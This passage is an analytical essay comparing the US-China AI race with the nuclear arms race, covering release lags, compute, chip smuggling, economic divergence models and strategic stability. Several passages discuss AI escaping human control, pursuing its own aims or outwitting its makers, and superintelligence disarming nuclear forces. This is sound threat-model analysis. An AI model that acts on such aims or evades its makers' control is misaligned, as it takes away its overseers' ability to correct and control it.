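All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. Companies finish models before they release them, and Epoch notes that the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best ones for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If American companies hold a model for *h* months before release and Chinese companies hold theirs for *k* months, the lag in first possession is

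public lag + *h* − *k*.

If the public lag were seven months, the American delay three and the Chinese delay one, the real lag would be nine months. Nobody outside the companies knows either delay, and both change from one model to the next. American analysts in the 1950s had a similar problem, since they could count Soviet bombers at an air show but not in the factories.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available. The company said the model was much better at hacking than earlier models, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* examined the public evidence and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. It was less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. As far as outsiders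 could tell, one American company had a monopoly on this level of hacking skill.

Anthropic partly ended the restriction on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. China took longer to catch up. In July the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Moonshot's new Kimi K3 and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, the best models used an average of 20 to run code of their own choosing, while Kimi K3 did not do so with any. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, on average the best American models reached step 28.5 of 32 and Kimi K3 reached step 17, though Kimi K3 completed the whole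 attack in one of its ten attempts.

By October the best open-weight model for hacking was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts it level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. That was about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it is hard to say whether GLM-5.3 had matched that model. The American monopoly on this capability thus lasted at least three months and perhaps more than six. Its main known use was defensive, giving the organisations with access some time to repair their software before others could attack it with similar tools.

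### Who has more chips

Compute, the processing power available to train and run models, is the closest thing in AI to a nuclear stockpile. Analysts usually count it in H100 equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

The United States is much further ahead by this measure than by the test scores. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and domestic production that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The ratio is about 7 to 1, the same as the American lead in strategic warheads in 1962.

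The gap in chip production is larger still. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. But Nvidia's average chip is more than six times as fast on paper. Chip counts leave out this difference, as a count of bombs in 1955 would if it didn't separate hydrogen bombs from fission bombs. Measured in compute, Huawei's expected output is 880,000 H100 equivalents and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei would make just under 4% as much as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range.

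Even that output depends partly on foreign parts. The fastest AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor), and China makes little of it. By Epoch's figures, about a third of Huawei's chips for 2026 use foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smugglers brought in.

Several Chinese companies besides Huawei make AI chips in smaller numbers. In the United States, Google, like Nvidia, designs its own. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Google's partner Broadcom shipped about two million H100 equivalents of Google's chips, more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

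The gap between the two countries' largest single sites is wider than the gap between their national totals. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and company statements that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 81,000 H100 equivalents in August 2026, up from 41,000 in May. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Horinger is one of China's largest AI sites, but Epoch's estimate doesn't establish that it is the largest. The size of one site matters most for training a single large model, which is easier when all the chips are close together.

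The H100 equivalent is a rough unit, and it probably understates what Chinese chips can do when running trained models. A chip producing text spends much of its time fetching data from memory, so memory speed can matter more than arithmetic. Epoch assumes that Huawei's best chip of 2026 costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the Huawei chip does less than a third as much arithmetic per dollar as the B300 but has the same memory speed per dollar.

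Counting chips can also overstate how much computing power China can use, because a chip counts in full even when it sits idle after a software failure or while waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software that developers need for Chinese chips as unstable and full of bugs.

### Smuggled and rented chips

American export controls have barred the sale of the best chips to China since October 2022, so some of the chips China has don't appear in official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI compute. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

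Epoch estimated the number in two ways. One starts with chips that went missing outside China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, which Epoch then adjusts for false allegations, chips that never reached China, and undetected smuggling. The other starts with the black market inside China and multiplies the number of sellers by how much each sells. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that the authorities and journalists catch. Epoch allows for anything between 10% and 80%, and the total depends heavily on that guess.

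Trade statistics offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch thinks smuggling could explain the difference. If China's 10% share left out all smuggled chips, and those chips really were a third of its total, its share would be closer to 15%, and the American lead would be about 5 to 1 instead of about 7 to 1.

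Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which is mostly legal. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives these median estimates of all the computing power they could use.

| How Chinese companies get the compute | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
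| Chinese manufacture | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100 equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. A second ChinaTalk author, who worked backwards from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but it could be luck because the ranges are wide.

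Rented chips are the largest item and the least certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives limits of 670,000 and nine million H100 equivalents for what Chinese companies could be renting. The limits are so far apart because the companies that own the chips don't publish who uses them. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can train large models on rented chips so far from China. It seems to overstate the problem, since a company can do a whole training run inside one foreign data centre.

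Rented compute is also less secure than compute at home, because a foreign government can order the owner to stop serving Chinese customers. China could use these chips today but could not count on them in a crisis with the United States. American bombers similarly depended on British bases during the atomic monopoly.

The balance also depends on American policy. The Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make itself until at least 2028. An H200 counts as about one H100 equivalent, so the sale would roughly double ChinaTalk's total for China. No comparable decision could have changed the nuclear balance, because the United States and the Soviet Union did not sell each other warheads.

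### How many copies each side can run

Measuring only the lead in time or only the lead in compute misses their combined effect. Suppose the leader has seven million H100 equivalents for running models, the follower has one million, and each running copy of a model needs ten of them. On the day the leader finishes its new model, it can run 700,000 copies and the follower can run none. Seven months later, the follower finishes an equally good model. By the usual measure it has caught up, but it can run only 100,000 copies.

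If the leader used all its chips, its copies did 4.9 million copy-months of work in those seven months. The follower would need 49 months, or just over four years, to do the same amount.

More generally, let *c* be the follower's compute as a share of the leader's, *u* the useful work it gets from each unit of compute relative to the leader, and *m* the compute its model needs per copy relative to the leader's model. The follower can then run

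*c* × *u* / *m*

copies for each one the leader runs. The values below are made up to show how much each term matters.

| The follower's situation | Copies for every 100 the leader runs |
|---|---|
| A seventh of the compute, equal in everything else | 14 |
| Its model needs half as much compute | 29 |
| Its chips do only 60% as much useful work | 9 |
| Both of these together | 17 |
| Rented chips raise its compute to a fifth of the leader's | 20 |
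| Its model needs a seventh as much compute | 100 |

A model that needs less compute lets the same chips do more work, much as multiple warheads let the same missiles hit more targets. But a follower with a seventh as many chips could make up the difference only if its model needed a seventh as much compute as the leader's and the leader failed to copy the improvement.

The evidence on cost suggests that Chinese models have had a smaller advantage than this, and may be losing it. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less than the American model's to 41% more. The largest saving resembles the second row of the table. In December, according to Huxiu, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while the Chinese GLM-5.4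 scored 42 and cost $5.08. If cost reflected compute, *m* would be about five, and a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute could run only three copies for every 100 the leader ran.

Prices are an imperfect guide to *m*, because they include profit margins and the cost of scarce chips, and GLM-5.4 is only one Chinese model. The number of copies is also a poor guide to performance on work that can't be divided. A thousand copies can search a thousand programs for flaws, but they may not solve one hard problem faster than a single copy. Both countries must also split their chips between running models and training new ones.

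Each country's compute is also spread over several companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, points out that three companies lead in the United States, while dozens in China make competitive models. Gul sees this as a strength, since China's progress doesn't depend on any one company. But it also divides a smaller supply of chips among more companies. If seven Chinese companies shared the follower's million H100 equivalents equally, each could run about 14,000 copies, or 2% of the leader's total.

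### Who uses it more

The United States has a large lead in revenue. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Anthropic was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year in July 2026 and OpenAI at $40 billion in August, according to *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic*, an article by the Finnish asset manager Evli that cites Bloomberg. Anthropic's figure is somewhat inflated relative to OpenAI's because, when customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole price and OpenAI counts only its own share, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*.

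China looks much stronger when measured by how much people use its models. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can send work to models from many companies. Evli reports that Chinese models' share of its traffic rose from about 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later. In the 30 days to early October 2026, the most-used model on OpenRouter was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which handled about 85 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

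Both figures can be right because Chinese companies charge little, and because anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its maker. OpenRouter is also a poor sample of the market, because its customers are developers who compare prices, and it does not count people who use ChatGPT directly or companies that buy directly from Anthropic. The Chinese share of use worldwide is therefore probably between 10% and 48%.

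Open-weight models also complicate the calculation about copies, because an American company can run a Chinese model on American chips. A shortage of chips in China therefore does not limit how widely the model spreads. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy, often in ways that were hard to track. Its members regard this as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. But the copies in American data centres serve American users, so they add more to China's influence than to its capacity.

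Which country leads also depends on the kind of AI. Gul ranks Seedance, from the Chinese company ByteDance, among the most capable video generators. He also argues that China puts more effort into spreading AI through its economy, while American companies concentrate on the most advanced models. A country with slightly worse models could benefit more from them if its factories and offices adopted them sooner, but revenue and token counts are poor measures of that benefit.

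Military use is the hardest to measure. There is no public count of either military's AI systems comparable to the counts of warheads and missiles. The House committee's report has an annex on the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, but links between a company and a military don't show how well soldiers use the company's models. A good model is of little use to an army without secure computers, suitable data and trained people. Counting the best models could therefore mislead, just as counting American bombers in 1948 could, since most of them could not carry an atomic bomb.

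Hacking is the military use of AI that outsiders can test most directly, and the best American models were well ahead of Kimi K3 at it in July. But the two government institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards for the test. Ordinary customers would have faced those safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot also planned to let anyone download Kimi K3 by the end of the month. A government with full access to the best American models would have had the more capable hacking tool, but a criminal group or a country without that access might have been able to do more with Kimi K3.

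## Whether a lead in AI could last or become decisive

American companies are several months ahead of Chinese ones in AI, and the United States has added about seven times as much compute as China since 2022. China may close these gaps, as the Soviet Union closed most of its gaps with the United States in nuclear arms. But a lead in AI could also grow, because AI can help build better AI and earn money to buy more chips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to let its holder "achieve complete world domination". The atomic monopoly did not give the United States such an advantage. American planners doubted that even a fully successful bombing campaign would make the Soviet Union surrender.

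### An economic lead that feeds itself

A lead could become permanent without a war. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Tobias Sytsma (2026) models two rival economies to find when the richer one pulls ahead permanently. The model tracks four gaps between leader and follower: AI quality, deployment (how much work AI does in each economy), the hardware available to run AI, and other capital such as factories. Hardware affects income by limiting deployment.

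Let *y* be income per person, *k* capital per person, *x* the quality of technology and *z* deployment, all in natural logarithms, and let Δ stand for the gap between leader and follower. Then

Δ*y* = *α*Δ*k* + (1 − *α*)(Δ*x* + Δ*z*).

Here *α* is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. In ordinary ratios, the formula becomes

income ratio = (capital ratio)^0.3 × (quality ratio × deployment ratio)^0.7.

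The table applies this formula to made-up leads, which are not results from Sytsma's simulations. The last column assumes that investors have added capital to the leading economy until capital earns the same return in both economies.

| Leader's advantage | Leader's income per person, equal capital | Leader's income per person, after capital adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% better technology | 1.07 times the follower's | 1.1 times |
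| Seven times the deployment | 3.9 times | 7 times |
| Both | 4.2 times | 7.7 times |

Deployment here means all the labour available per person, human and artificial, so seven times as many chips would not always give a sevenfold lead. Suppose AI adds the equivalent of 10% to the follower's workforce and 70% to the leader's. The leader then has seven times as much AI labour but only 1.55 times as much labour in total. With equal capital, its income is about 1.36 times the follower's. If AI instead did ten times as much work as people in the follower's economy and 70 times as much in the leader's, the leader's income would be about 3.7 times the follower's. The American lead in chips would therefore matter much more to the economy once AI did most of the work.

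Copying shrinks the gap in quality. But wider use of AI produces data and experience that improve the models, better models are worth using more widely, and higher income pays for more hardware. Better AI may also speed up AI research directly. The model's self-reinforcement term sets the balance between this last effect and copying. At −0.14, a gap in quality halves in about five years if nothing else affects it. At 0.5, it doubles in about 17 months.

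Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted between three months and two years.

| Head start | Runs in which the gap closes | Leader 100 times richer, slow investment | Leader 100 times richer, fast investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45% | 53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46% | 57% |
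| 24 months | 20–22% | 58% | 62% |

In the remaining runs the gap tended to widen, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

These percentages are shares of the assumptions Sytsma sampled, not probabilities that a country will pull ahead. Sytsma drew the self-reinforcement term evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight assumed that a lead in quality reinforces itself. Those runs made up 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Roughly 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing progress reached that gap, compared with about 5% of the runs without it. A head start eight times as long raised the share by only 16 to 20 percentage points. In this model, the size of the early lead matters much less than whether AI progress reinforces itself, and Sytsma's choice of range largely determined how often it did.

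The top of the range is a rough guess. Sytsma began with an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress about four times as fast, then assumed that half of this progress affects overall quality and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up despite copying. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and stays under human control, and that the feedbacks stay equally strong for 20 years. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster the further they fell behind, fewer runs would diverge, and the gap in those that did would eventually level off.

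The simulations are more useful for showing when a follower can still respond. Sytsma tested a broad effort to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware, starting when the leader was five times as rich. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs where progress did not speed up further progress, but in only 12% of those where it did. Sytsma leaves open whether an economic lead that large would bring military dominance.

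### Why a few months might be enough

Even with self-reinforcing progress, Sytsma's leaders took about ten years on average to become 100 times richer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that military dominance could come much sooner. In his account, once AI can do AI research, a company can run huge numbers of artificial researchers and quickly reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. It can then use superintelligence to develop weapons. Aschenbrenner expected a century of military progress in less than a decade.

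The essay's main comparison is the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition suffered 292 deaths and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq suffered 20,000 to 50,000 deaths and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and that if progress were fast enough, a few months might be enough.

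A simple calculation shows how fast it would have to be. If progress runs *s* times as fast as before, a lead of *m* months is worth

*m* × *s* months

of progress at the old speed. A century in a decade means that *s* is 10, so a two-year lead would be worth 20 years, about the gap in the Gulf War. A seven-month lead would be worth just under six years. For seven months to be worth 20 years, progress would have to run 34 times as fast as before. Aschenbrenner's figure of a century in a decade therefore supports the claim about years better than the claim about months.

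Progress has sped up, though by far less than this. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. At that rate, a seven-month lead would be worth about 13 months at the earlier pace. But METR did not measure how much of the improvement came from AI doing research, and more chips or staff could also have contributed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the crucial role of AI coding agents in building new AI systems as arguably an early stage of self-reinforcing progress.

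Faster coding speeds up only part of the work of developing a model. If AI did half of that work ten times as fast and the rest took as long as before, development as a whole would be only 1.8 times as fast. For it to be 34 times as fast, the parts that AI could not speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish, would have to make up less than 3% of the original development time. This is a reason to doubt that a lead of months is already decisive just because AI writes most of a company's code, but the limit would loosen if AI also found ways to learn as much from fewer experiments.

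### Copying, theft and slow adoption

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first country to build very capable AI would gain a decisive advantage. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that had only today's models, but not necessarily one whose AI was a single step behind. So the leader would need to be many steps ahead, and the follower could do several things to prevent that.

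Competitors can narrow a lead through *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. A company that sells access to its model therefore also gives competitors material to learn from. Theft is faster still. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which could withstand a major operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level two or three and think that reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months. Aschenbrenner's essay also warns that China could steal an automated AI researcher, start its own rapid cycle of improvement and overtake the United States by taking fewer precautions.

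If China stole the best American model tomorrow, however, it would close the gap in quality but still have fewer chips to run the model on. In the made-up example, the leader would lose its 10% advantage in technology, which gave it 7% more income, but keep its advantage in deployment, which made it 3.9 times as rich. Theft would reduce a lead in research less than a lead in quality, because the country with more chips could still run more artificial researchers.

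Slow adoption can erode a lead even without theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's argument that countries are unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. Armed forces need many weapons, and progress in robotics, which could speed up their manufacture, has been comparatively slow. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* adds that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to absorb such a technology often mattered more than its ability to invent it.

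Suppose the leader's armed forces need five years to turn a new model into working weapons. A rival that gets an equally good model seven months later and needs only four years will have its weapons five months before the leader. If both need five years, the leader's advantage on the battlefield lasts seven months.

Hacking is the main exception, because it needs no new factories. Aschenbrenner suggested that the first superintelligent systems might hack and disable an enemy's armed forces before anyone had put the systems to wider use. That makes hacking the most plausible way to turn a lead of months into military power. But China has so far caught up in this area within about half a year, although the models involved were far from superintelligent.

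The leader would also have to control the AI it built. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a very rapid cycle of improvement, which would extend a lead the most, would also leave the least time to check that each new system followed instructions. If the AI escaped human control, no state would have a decisive advantage.

### Escaping nuclear retaliation

China and Russia have nuclear weapons, so an AI leader could dominate them only if it could prevent their retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue rivals, for example by destroying their power grids with a cyberweapon, but would still have to fear their missiles. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would not have to fear them, and only this would be a decisive strategic advantage.

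They suggest that AI might undermine a nuclear deterrent by making the ocean "transparent" so that submarines could be found, by locating mobile missile launchers, or by making an effective missile defence possible. Aschenbrenner also imagined huge numbers of mouse-sized drones sabotaging an enemy's nuclear forces, and robot factories building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

The earlier formula for the survivors of a first strike, *N*(1 − *p*), can include missile defence. If defences stop a share *d* of the surviving warheads, the number that arrive is on average

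*N*(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

If a rival had 500 warheads, a first strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave 25, and defences that stopped 90% of those would let two or three through. To have a 95% chance that none arrived, the attacker would need about 99% success in both the strike and the defence. Even this assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others. Failures would be more likely to come in groups, since a method that missed one submarine might well miss others of the same type. In the secret American study of 1963, even a near-perfect attack on known missile sites did not prevent tens of millions of American deaths.

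The rival could also develop countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks these could defeat even such methods as a superintelligence might devise. The Modern War Institute expects AI to help hide nuclear weapons as well as find them. For example, underwater drones could imitate the sound and movement of a missile submarine, and false images could mislead the software that analyses satellite pictures. Any lead in this contest might be short and hard to recognise while it lasted. A leader seven months ahead would have to find the weapons, build the means to destroy them and trust the results before the rival adapted.

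An attack on the rival's command systems would be quicker than building millions of drones, but the leader could not fully test it beforehand. Some states have also prepared for such an attack. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system for ordering retaliation if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike automatically if an attack endangered its command system. Rendall and colleagues warn that countries losing ground might hand more launch decisions to machines. Fear of an AI leader could therefore make accidental nuclear war more likely, even if the leader could never carry out a disarming attack.

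Rendall and colleagues also caution that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. That is a good reason not to call such an attack impossible. But a government that launched one would risk its own cities by relying on a system it could not fully understand, and nothing demonstrated so far comes close to the success rates the attack would need.

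### Sabotaging the leader first

A country that expected a rival to gain a strategic monopoly would have a strong reason to act before that happened. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already limits how far ahead any state can get. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which both sides had assured retaliation. Rivals might intervene even if they did not fear conquest, because other countries would also be in danger if the leader lost control of its AI.

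Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly hostile steps a rival could take. It could begin by spying on AI companies, then secretly corrupt training data or cause chips to fail. If that did not work, it could openly attack data centres or their power supplies with malicious software and, as a last resort, missiles. They consider these attacks fairly easy to carry out and very hard to prevent. Putting a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it.

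To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to state clearly what would provoke each response, to put large data centres far from cities, and to allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They expect the standoff to buy time for such agreements but not to last for decades.

Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project resembles mutual assured destruction less than its name suggests. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate. A country that feared another's superintelligence would have to strike beforehand, while sabotage could still work, so its threat is closer to preventive war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states may act this way, citing American planning against China's nuclear programme and Bertrand Russell, who they say proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. But neither case led to an attack, partly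 because nobody could be sure that one would end the danger.

A preventive attack would be harder to time than it was with the bomb. The United States detected the first Soviet test within days, and even then some officials doubted the evidence. The Modern War Institute points out that no comparable signal would show that a rival had reached superintelligence or that its AI had begun to improve itself. A country might act too late if it waited for proof, or bomb a data centre serving ordinary customers if it acted on suspicion.

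One successful attack might not be enough to erase a lead. Suppose the leader's compute is spread equally over five sites and sabotage closes two of them for six months. The leader loses 40% of its compute, or about 2.4 months of work. A rival that had been seven months behind would still be more than four months behind, and the leader would now be on guard. An attack would do more damage if it hit the site where the leader was training its most important model, but the attacker would need to know which site that was.

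Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that sabotage cannot stop algorithms and chips from improving, which would gradually let smaller and better-hidden sites do the same work. They also note that cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars between capable states. If AI made computer systems easier to defend, missiles would be the only means of sabotage left, and a mistaken attack on a data centre could start a nuclear war. The threat would also work only if the leading state believed it, and a government that did not think superintelligence was close might not expect anyone to risk war over a computer project. They still see some value in deterrence for temporarily slowing development.

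Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless. They think this could change if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly, because leaders might then accept the kind of risk Kennedy took over Cuba. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status is already disputed.

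Covert sabotage therefore seems much more likely than an open attack, though much less likely to stop a determined leader. It could still matter if the lead is only a few months, since a few successful operations could erase it.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium because both are physical, hard to produce and possible to track. The history of the Soviet bomb supports part of this comparison. Klaus Fuchs could pass on the bomb's design but not the uranium for it, just as a hacker could steal a model but not the chips to run it.

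AI models are nevertheless much easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Every extra bomb needed more uranium or plutonium, and the Soviet Union took about seven years to get from its first test to a small intercontinental bomber force. A company with a better model can put it on all its suitable chips within days, and a thief can do the same. In AI, the delay between first having a capability and using it widely can be very short for software, though it may still be long for weapons and factories.

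Unlike a stockpile of warheads, AI also earns money in peacetime. In Sytsma's model this income pays for more hardware, so a commercial lead can grow in a way that the American lead in bombs could not. But selling AI also lets rivals study and distil it. Civilian uses also make it harder to treat a rival's progress as a threat, because the same data centre might be used to run a hospital's software or to design weapons.

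In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) compares the American president, who has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, with the heads of a few private companies, who decide when to release powerful AI models. Any harm from a release comes later, when other people misuse the models. Gibbons cites two other experts who argue that nothing in the nuclear world resembles releasing a powerful, improvable technology to the public, but still finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving single individuals so much responsibility.

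Private ownership also makes "the American lead" a misleading phrase. Truman could decide who held the atomic stockpile because the government owned all of it. The best American models belong to companies that compete with one another and serve customers in many countries. A government may be able to buy or demand access, but its armed forces gain nothing from the country's most advanced model until it does. If the model is open-weight, foreign governments can use it too.

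Modern War Institute raises another difference between the two technologies. Nuclear security depends on controlling the people who handle the weapons, but the owners of an advanced AI would also have to control the system itself, because it might pursue its own aims or outwit its makers. A larger nuclear arsenal might not make the United States safer, but the warheads could not turn against the country on their own.

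In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects to the comfort people take from comparing AI with the nuclear arms race. They know that governments managed that race and that the West "won the Cold War", so the comparison reassures them about AI, even though nobody knows how it will turn out. The objection has force, since some of the good fortune of those years depended on people like Vasili Arkhipov, who reportedly refused to agree to fire a nuclear torpedo in 1962.
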